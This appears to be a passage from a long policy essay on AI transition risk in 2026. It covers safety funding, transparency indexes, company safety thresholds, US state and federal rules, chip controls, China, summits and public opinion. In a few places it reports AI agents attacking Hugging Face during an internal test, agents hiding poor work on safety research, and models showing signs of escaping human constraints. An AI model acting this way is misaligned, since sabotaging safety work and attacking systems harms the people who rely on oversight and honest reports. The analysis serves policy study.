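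Philanthropy may soon grow much faster. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the head of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving across all causes once Anthropic and OpenAI have gone public. If 5 percent of that went to AI safety, it would come to $2 billion a year, nearly six times what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. New projects are already planning for growth. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* describes grants of up to $20 million for new safety organizations and an institute that hopes to employ 30 to 100 mathematicians by September 2027.

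This money depends on the value of the companies that safety groups are supposed to scrutinize. Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents after the July attack, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving and its main partner try to limit this conflict of interest by giving away their shares in AI companies by default. But a slowdown that made AI companies less valuable could still reduce donations to safety research during the period when that research was supposed to catch up.

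Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked several people how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One cited an AI model's estimate of 10 percent but thought the true figure was higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. That argument applies better to a technical failure than to a deliberate pause. A pause would reduce the danger only if researchers used the time, so funders who want one to work should set money aside before it starts.

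### Are companies becoming more open?

Outsiders can judge a company's precautions only from what it discloses. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies three times on how much they disclose about how they build their models, how the models work and how people use them. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the latest results, from which the earlier averages can be calculated.

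| Edition | Companies | Average out of 100 | Highest score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | 100 indicators |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same indicators; six companies added, two dropped |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Updated, harder indicators; four companies scored for the first time |

The rise in 2024 reflected real improvement by companies, at least in their scores. All eight companies scored in both of the first two editions improved, by an average of 19 points, although OpenAI gained only one. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. IBM's score of 95 also raised the 2025 average, which would be about 36 without it.

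The 17-point drop does not prove that companies became more secretive, because a company that disclosed as much in 2025 as in 2024 could still have lost points. The second- and third-ranked companies did score lower than the companies in those places a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company values it, not on industry-wide incentives. Without such incentives, there is little reason to expect transparency to improve on its own.

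A second index, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), assesses safety directly. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The first edition, in 2024, covered six companies. According to the forum post *Future of Life Institute AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, Anthropic received a C and the other five received a D+ or lower. The table compares the two latest editions. Existential safety means preparation for AI that could escape human control or cause a comparable catastrophe.

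| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four got a lower grade in the later one and only Meta got a higher grade. The experts choose their own weights and may expect more as AI becomes more dangerous, so a lower grade doesn't always mean a company is doing less. The evidence also ends on June 3, before the Hugging Face attack. But the grades don't support the idea that company practice improves every year.

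The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models neared dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Over the same period, the companies published longer and more detailed safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that this system of voluntary commitments has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

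### How far safety thresholds differ

Most frameworks set thresholds, levels of capability at which a company must add safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in three areas.

The companies' thresholds differ most on hacking. OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the model would cause. Anthropic left its threshold undecided, then dropped the category in February 2026.

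Two models from April show how company safety policies can treat similar capabilities differently. GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI applied the safeguards that its framework required. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, while AISI reported three that month. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 by either count, but it triggered no formal response under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic delayed the model anyway, so the public was relying on the company's judgment, which could change under pressure, rather than on a rule.

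All three companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons describe roughly the same danger, a model that gives substantial help to people with limited training. Anthropic has said its own threshold is worded too vaguely to tell with confidence whether a model has crossed it. Its trials cover most of the process, from planning an attack to carrying it out, but they are not standardized and outsiders can't repeat them. The evidence therefore doesn't yet support a shared numerical limit.

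Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which a model reaches if it speeds up progress to at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months. The doubling that METR estimates at Anthropic would not reach it. A model that did would bring 15 months of ordinary progress, or about 17 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, before anyone could confirm the result. The threshold is clear and easy to audit, but it would work much better as a stopping point than as an early warning.

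For hacking, they estimate the yearly harm from each type of attack as

N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that one succeeds and h the harm it does. They then subtract the harm that would happen without AI and adjust for how widely the model is available. Their illustrative figure for the most advanced models is $68 billion a year with open public access. Even if defenders used AI to cancel out all the extra common crime, such as phishing, $18 billion would remain. The inputs are mostly the researchers' own guesses, so the totals are less useful than the method.

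Only models kept for internal use fall clearly below the $1 billion reference point. That is reasonable for criminal misuse, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. A company could meet a strict limit on release and still run its most dangerous systems internally every day.

Many frameworks also judge a new model against AI that is already available. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. If a rule allows each model to be 20 percent more dangerous than the last, five releases could multiply the danger by about 2.5 without breaking the rule.

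### State laws, release controls and federal bills

Three US states have turned parts of this voluntary system into law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) details the California and New York laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) details the Illinois audits. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the three proposals before Congress in December.

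| Rule | Main requirements | Start | Danger it could reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 | Failures that recur because outsiders never hear of them |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | January 2027 | The same, with faster warning |
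| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Companies quietly breaking their own rules to keep up with rivals |
| Federal release controls | Early government access to models and case-by-case limits on release | June 2026 | Misuse of newly released models |
| FRONTIER Act | A federal regulator that can block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Not law | Release of models that evaluators find dangerous |
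| MONITOR Act | A similar regulator, plus approval before an advanced model is released | Not law | The same, with the check always coming first |
| SAFE AI Act | Evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, possible limits on the pace of progress | Draft; most measures 18 months after passage | Dangerous internal use and rapid advances in capability |

The state laws mostly help people find out about problems. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A regulator would learn of a covered incident within days under either law's reporting deadline, whereas the Australian government did not learn of the Medicare breach for about three months. Earlier reports leave more time to fix a failure before the next model is released.

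None of the three requires companies to meet an outside safety standard. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that the Illinois audits check only whether a company follows its own framework, so a company could pass with a weak one. Audits could still ease competitive pressure, because a developer that can verify its competitors' precautions has less reason to abandon its own. They would do this better if all the frameworks used the same thresholds.

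The federal government has gone further without a new law. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary system for companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Hashim reports that officials were to approve access one customer at a time, with no defined standard for what makes a model safe.

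These controls took effect within days, faster than any legislature could have acted. They delayed the use of powerful hacking tools by people outside the companies and may have given defenders a little time. But Leicht notes in *The Flood* that developers can avoid them by using their best models only internally. Internal models can still escape, be stolen or help build more dangerous successors, so release controls do little about the dangers that most worry alignment researchers.

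All three December proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act would do the most to reduce transition risk because it covers systems before release, partly through the kind of evaluators that Anthropic's leaders also want. It has only one Republican backer, though. An earlier House draft from June would have made auditors judge whether a company's precautions were adequate. In exchange, it would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, and leaders of both parties were reluctant to support it.

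### The charge that safety work speeds up AI

Some people doubt that a growing safety field lowers risk, because safety work can make AI more capable. Learning from human feedback began as a safety method and then helped make chatbots useful. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 preprints on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and by then it was standard practice across the industry. Companies founded on safety concerns can also add to the AI race. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* called Anthropic's position a paradox because the company studied the dangers of advanced models by building them.

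The usual reply is that useful safety research needs advanced models. *The Checklist*, an essay on how an AI developer could succeed at safety, ranks staying close to the frontier as perhaps the top priority for now, within strict safety limits. A company that fell behind would lose most of its chance to contribute. For example, some agents have hidden their poor work on safety research, and models from 2022 were not capable enough for researchers to study this behavior in them.

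Both sides could agree on a rough test of whether a project that speeds up the transition is worthwhile. If other people's safety work lowers transition risk by 10 percent a year, bringing the transition forward by one month forgoes a reduction of about 0.8 percent. The project is worthwhile only if its own results lower the risk by more than that. A discovery that makes AI 10 percent more capable, and so brings the transition forward by about 50 days, would have to lower the risk by more than about 1.4 percent.

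By this test, most work on detecting deception or protecting models from theft looks worthwhile, because it does little to speed up AI. Developing a better training method is harder to justify, and founding another frontier company is harder still. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces Nathan Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic, which include its $500 billion in deals for computing power. Spending on that scale could speed up the whole industry by far more than a month, so Anthropic's safety research would have to be exceptionally valuable to make up for it.

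### Whether companies will capture the rules

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to pursue regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves instead of the public. Albergotti (2025), who covered the dispute in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's leaders sincerely believed their warnings. Mowshowitz adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage employees from discussing existential risk, which would be strange if the warnings were marketing.

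People can be sincere and still write rules that favor themselves. In October 2026, a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked. It would have overridden some state laws and, in Calvin's view, made it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Anthropic promised to revise it.

Other evidence counts against regulatory capture. The RAISE Act's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they don't burden smaller companies. Some industry leaders have also paid to prevent regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that aimed to discourage regulation and began with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

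The effect on transition risk also depends on the kind of regulatory capture. Rules that kept new competitors out would raise prices and concentrate power, but in the racing models, a race with fewer developers is usually safer. Rules that let a company choose a friendly auditor would be worse, because they would give the public false confidence in a dangerous system.

### Whether the rules will come in time

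Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes political institutions as very slow to act. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would not begin until July 2028. The full-speed sprint that the AI Futures Project describes could begin and end in those 18 months. Experts have also underestimated how quickly AI would advance. GovAI found that language models had already passed biological capability levels that specialists had not expected until after 2030.

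Because lawmaking is slow, there is reason to want a later transition. A law that takes effect in July 2028 cannot make a transition that spring safer, but it would be in force for more than three years before one in 2032. Regulators could use those years to hire staff, learn from the first audits and correct bad thresholds. Rules lower risk in steps, on the dates they take effect, so a short delay that ends just before such a date may achieve very little.

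The benefit lasts only as long as the rules stay in place. Companies weakened their pause pledges within a few years of making them, and a later Congress could override the state laws. The government can also change its release controls much more easily than it can change a statute. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that, as of early November, officials would not disclose how the testing system worked, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was getting stricter or weaker.

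## Geopolitical rivalry and public attitudes since 2023

American rules don't bind Chinese developers, and politics can get worse during a delay. People who favor a fast transition often think the world is becoming a worse place to build powerful AI, so they expect w, the yearly rise in risk from worsening conditions, to be large. The record since 2023 is short, but it is enough to check parts of that claim.

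### The American lead over China

In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei accepted that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, a common argument against regulating American AI companies. He argued that the United States should therefore build a lead first. With a two-year lead, it could spend six months on safety and still be ahead, but if the two countries were level, neither would have much reason to stop.

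In Gan's model, which gives rough estimates, about six months of pure safety work before the sprint lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 29 percent. If a country with a lead of only six months also used a quarter of it for safety work, it would get six weeks, and the chance would fall only to about 62 percent.

The actual American lead over China is much closer to six months than to two years. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

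Several groups made newer estimates in 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and in July it published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from a Beijing company. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares hacking ability. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, compared the length of tasks that models can complete, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* explains. The engineer Sebastian Raschka looked up how much earlier a closed model had reached the same score as each open-weight release, and HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) summarizes the results.

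| Model | Ability compared | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | about 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | about 4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 | Barry |
| Best open-weight models, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | General | 2 | Raschka |

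The estimates differ partly because developers can prepare their models for well-known tests. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on DeepSeek's own published results, but CAISI's tests included some that the public can't see. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 tests, with open-weight models trailing by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six months on public ones. The larger figures are probably a better guide to how the models handle unfamiliar work.

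Raschka's two-month estimate also describes the gap on the day Moonshot published the model's weights. By December 3, the gap had grown from 64 days to 93 only because a month had passed. A follower's gap keeps growing until its next release, so any estimate made on release day will be lower than the average gap.

This helps explain a false alarm in July, when Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had erased a lead that officials put at six to 12 months. A week after K3's release, a joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, about as far as the second-best model in AISI's April results, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology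 gap with US* (2026) reports that K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

The American lead over China in AI has shrunk since 2023. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap between the two countries' best models at 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, depending on the test, and 2.7 percent in early 2026. The gap narrowed even though American private investment in AI was 23 times China's. But most of the narrowing probably came early. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and the 2026 estimates show no clear trend.

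Faster progress at the frontier can also shorten a lead in months without bringing the follower any closer in ability. In the first months of 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the Epoch AI index. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would have equaled seven months. The lead in months determines how long a front-runner can pause.

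The number of competitors has grown more clearly than their strength. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens of strong developers in China. In most models of an AI race, more competitors mean more danger, but a company that is six months behind and short of chips adds less danger than a new one at the frontier would. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Western companies can coordinate because one law can cover them all. Chinese law can likewise cover all Chinese companies, so an agreement between the two governments could cover dozens of developers at once.

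### Chip controls

The United States has been trying to widen its lead since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A year later it restricted more chips and extended the licensing rules to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

Policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes it as a worldwide licensing requirement for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, though it kept the older controls on China (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). That November, after trade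 talks with China, the administration suspended for a year a rule that automatically restricted companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. That rule had been in force for about six weeks (Swanson, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025).

Chinese companies rented advanced AI chips that they could not buy. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of these chips, as data centers there sold computing time to customers in China.

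A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets this practice. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know the center will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centers that already provide more have 90 days to get a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

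By a rough calculation, the 750 chips that can be rented under the rule are enough for research and modest models but not for training at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, its best model of 2025. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and companies might get 40 percent of that in practice, so 750 of them would need about five months to do that training. Epoch AI's much less certain estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take the same chips more than 50 years.

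Early signs suggest that the controls matter. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed releases because it has less access to chips, and estimates that the gap could grow to nine months. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses foreign access entirely. But the rule may not last. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes signs that American agencies disagreed about issuing it, and notes that the Commerce Department had earlier asked Congress for new powers to do something similar.

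Amodei makes the main argument that such controls lower risk. He argues that they widen the lead without requiring American companies to go faster, which leaves extra months for safety. In his June 2026 essay, he also wanted democracies to share chips freely among themselves, withhold them from everyone else, and make it attractive for other countries to join.

The controls could also raise risk. A government that believes its rival wants to keep it permanently behind has reason to hurry and little reason to trust an offer to slow down together. The controls also encourage China to build its own chip supply, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips. Goldstein (2026) suggests in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the American advantage may not last because it rests mainly on computing power, which China is determined to match.

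The United States may also never use its lead over China to slow AI development. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that the fear of falling behind is partly psychological and draws on weak evidence. For instance, people worry that Chinese researchers are going home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't use that power to build frontier models without advanced chips.

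If Qian is right, chip controls could keep lengthening the lead without making the transition safer. Amodei's plan needs a government that decides in advance how large a lead is enough and then gives up part of it. No administration has named a figure. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that he took China's progress as a reason not to slow AI through heavy regulation.

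### Distillation and China's own controls

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. They named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The dispute had been growing since July, when the White House hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) reports that American industry objected at once, and that by the end of that week 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting open models.

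It is uncertain how much distillation has contributed to the narrowing gap between US and Chinese AI models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

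How much a rival depends on distillation affects what would happen if American companies paused. Suppose a rival stays seven months behind and owes half its progress to distillation. If the front-runner stops for a year, the rival could catch up after seven months, but it would then have no stronger model to learn from. In the remaining five months it would make only two and a half months' worth of progress, compared with five for a rival that relied on its own research. Stopping distillation would lengthen the American lead at first, but it might force Chinese developers to become more independent, which would make a later pause by American companies riskier.

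Distillation can also spread dangerous abilities to models with weaker safeguards. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 to turn software flaws into working attacks in ten tasks, and the model never refused. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models in the comparison. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such attacks either. But Chinese developers have shown some concern about these dangers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing that model's weights because of the hacking risk.

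China responded on October 16, 2026 by proposing its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

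The draft could lower risk a little, because officials who license exports would learn what companies have built, and any future agreement would depend on that knowledge. It could also raise risk by further separating the two countries' AI industries, so that each side knows less about the other's progress and assumes the worst. Because the draft exempts public releases, both effects are likely to be small for now.

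### Summits and declarations

Governments began meeting about the dangers of AI in the same period. In November 2023, China and the United States both signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Both countries signed only one of the four later texts in the table below, the New Delhi declaration.

| Date | Text | Signers | United States | China |
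|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 countries | No | Yes |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | More than 80 countries | Yes | Yes |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 6 countries and 10 companies | No | No |

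The number of signers rose until early 2026, but attention shifted from catastrophe toward economic benefits and access. The organizers called the first meeting a safety summit, the Paris one an action summit and the Indian one an impact summit. Companies made the strongest promises. At Seoul, 16 of them, including the Chinese company now called Z.ai, pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its most severe risks below limits they had set. Several American companies have since weakened their own versions of that pledge.

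The Paris Call returned to safety with far fewer signers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined, but Google and Meta did not. Signers promise shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) points out that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree on a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year looks very short, since the Bletchley Declaration was three years old by then and had led to no binding limit that both China and the United States accept.

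### Whether shared fear is growing

Leaders in both countries talk about the dangers of AI more than they did, but their fears differ. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could threaten the country's political security if "hostile forces" used it. Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026) reports that he named Claude and GPT as examples of models that make hacking easier. Fear that an enemy will use AI gives a country a reason to catch up, so it can speed up a race.

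Fear of losing control of AI is a better basis for cooperation, because the danger doesn't depend on who builds the system. In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the forum post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

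The essay in the Party's main journal looks like evidence of at least some real concern about AI risk, though it is not a policy. Goldstein is more skeptical and thinks China has shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce America's advantage. But a government that only wanted to slow its rival could express concern to foreign diplomats without publishing an essay that might alarm its own officials.

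Donald Trump's language on AI risk has changed more than his position. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he announced a task force on superintelligence. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

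The condition about China matters most for timing because it makes American restraint depend on America's lead. The latest American measures to protect that lead came in the same weeks as the warmer statements about guardrails. Shared fear is growing alongside rivalry, but so far the legally binding rules have come from rivalry. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said he was fairly skeptical about cooperation but thought a truly convincing demonstration of danger to civilization might change that. The July attack on Hugging Face fell short of such a demonstration, though it came closer than any earlier event.

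### Public opinion

Americans were already uneasy about AI in August 2023, when Pew Research Center found that 52 percent of US adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. The figure was 50 percent in 2025. In October 2026, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported that 64 percent of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compares five surveys and cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

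These surveys used different questions, so comparing them can't show how much opinion changed in 2026. They do show that worry is widespread across political parties. That gives politicians a reason to act, though what they do depends on which worries affect how people vote.

In the November 2026 elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures that would restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against the industry on nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents of data centers complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Amodei thinks the hostility is largely an outlet for broader economic anxiety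 about AI.

Restrictions like these are a crude way to reduce transition risk. A company that can't build in one town can look for another. The restrictions also apply equally to data centers that test models for dangerous behavior and those that train the next generation. If enough towns refuse, American computing power will grow more slowly. That delay would be the one clear safety benefit, but safety researchers would also have less computing power, and the lead over China would shrink unless China slowed down too.

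Alarmed governments can also act crudely. *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, a July article in Hindustan Times, describes how Washington's unpredictable decisions about access to the best American models encouraged customers to try Chinese ones. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models, use of the top American and Chinese labs was about equal in May. In June, American use rose by two thirds and Chinese use tripled, which would give the Chinese labs about 64 percent of the combined total. Part of the Chinese labs' growth came from low prices, and OpenRouter is a small part of the industry, but poorly designed precautions can send business to developers with weaker safeguards.

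Amodei is more hopeful. In his June essay he called the public backlash "remarkable" and thought it had made policymakers unusually open to forward-looking rules. The state laws on company disclosure and the bills before Congress give this view some support. But by December local voters had blocked dozens of projects, while Congress had passed none of those bills.

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Public pressure to slow down is therefore strongest where the leading companies are. That could slow AI development in the United States but not in China, which would use up the American lead. But public opinion probably constrains China's government less than it constrains elected ones, so the survey is a better guide to what American politicians will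 do than to what Chinese leaders will do.

### From three years to several decades

Three years is too short to measure even a trend that would eventually be decisive. If the American lead shrank by one month a year, it would fall from seven months to zero in seven years, but by only three months in the first three. Epoch AI's estimates for 2023 to 2025 vary by ten months, so an analyst couldn't reliably distinguish this decline from no change.

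Policy has been even less steady than the lead. The United States gave up on enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule after four months and suspended its rule on affiliated companies after six weeks. Trump went from talking about a "hoax" to talking about guardrails in less than two months. A forecast that American chip policy would stay as it was in January 2025 would have been wrong by May, and the same forecast made in November 2025 would have been wrong a year later.

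The record is a reasonable guide for a delay of a year or two, because most of the same leaders and companies will be in place. Trade restrictions and accusations have multiplied faster than agreements, which suggests that w is above zero. But American companies still lead and neither government has given up on talking about safety, so the record doesn't suggest that w is rising steeply.

A delay of decades would allow changes that can't be predicted from the record since 2023. Goldstein cites Anthropic's observation that earlier arms-control agreements took decades to build up their inspection systems and the trust behind them. A transition in 2028 would come too early for similar systems and trust to develop. By 2045 they might exist, or a war over Taiwan might have destroyed the factories that make most advanced chips. No Chinese model led the Epoch index from 2023 to 2025, but three years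 is little evidence about the next twenty. Forethought's guess that China is about as likely as the United States to lead by 2045 therefore has to rest on views about economics and politics.

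## The 2026 attempts to slow AI development

In late 2026 Anthropic began a slowdown of a few weeks, after months in which employees, executives and forecasters had argued that the industry needed a way to slow down. It is the closest thing yet to a trial of delay, and it is easier to study than a forecast about 2045, which nobody can check for a long time.

### From an option to slow down to a six-week delay

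Anthropic gave its reasons in June in *When AI builds itself*. By then, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its systems. If models came to build their successors without human help, rare faults in today's models could compound from one generation to the next. Anthropic thought a slowdown would probably be good if it worked, but that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change which company was in front. It expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Verification would be hard because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a pause would also need agreed rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

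In July the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year account of how the transition might go if the United States made only good choices. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the plan, calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's linchpin. Semafor's *View* describes a pause of a couple of years in frontier development, with elaborate checks against cheating, and compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set self-interest aside. The newsletter Faster, Please!, in *FP! Week In Review #41*, objects to the scenario's economics, in which output grows by an average of 100 percent a year through 2037 while employment falls to 12 percent. This objection gives reason to doubt the forecast of life under the deal, but it has little bearing on whether a delay would make AI safer.

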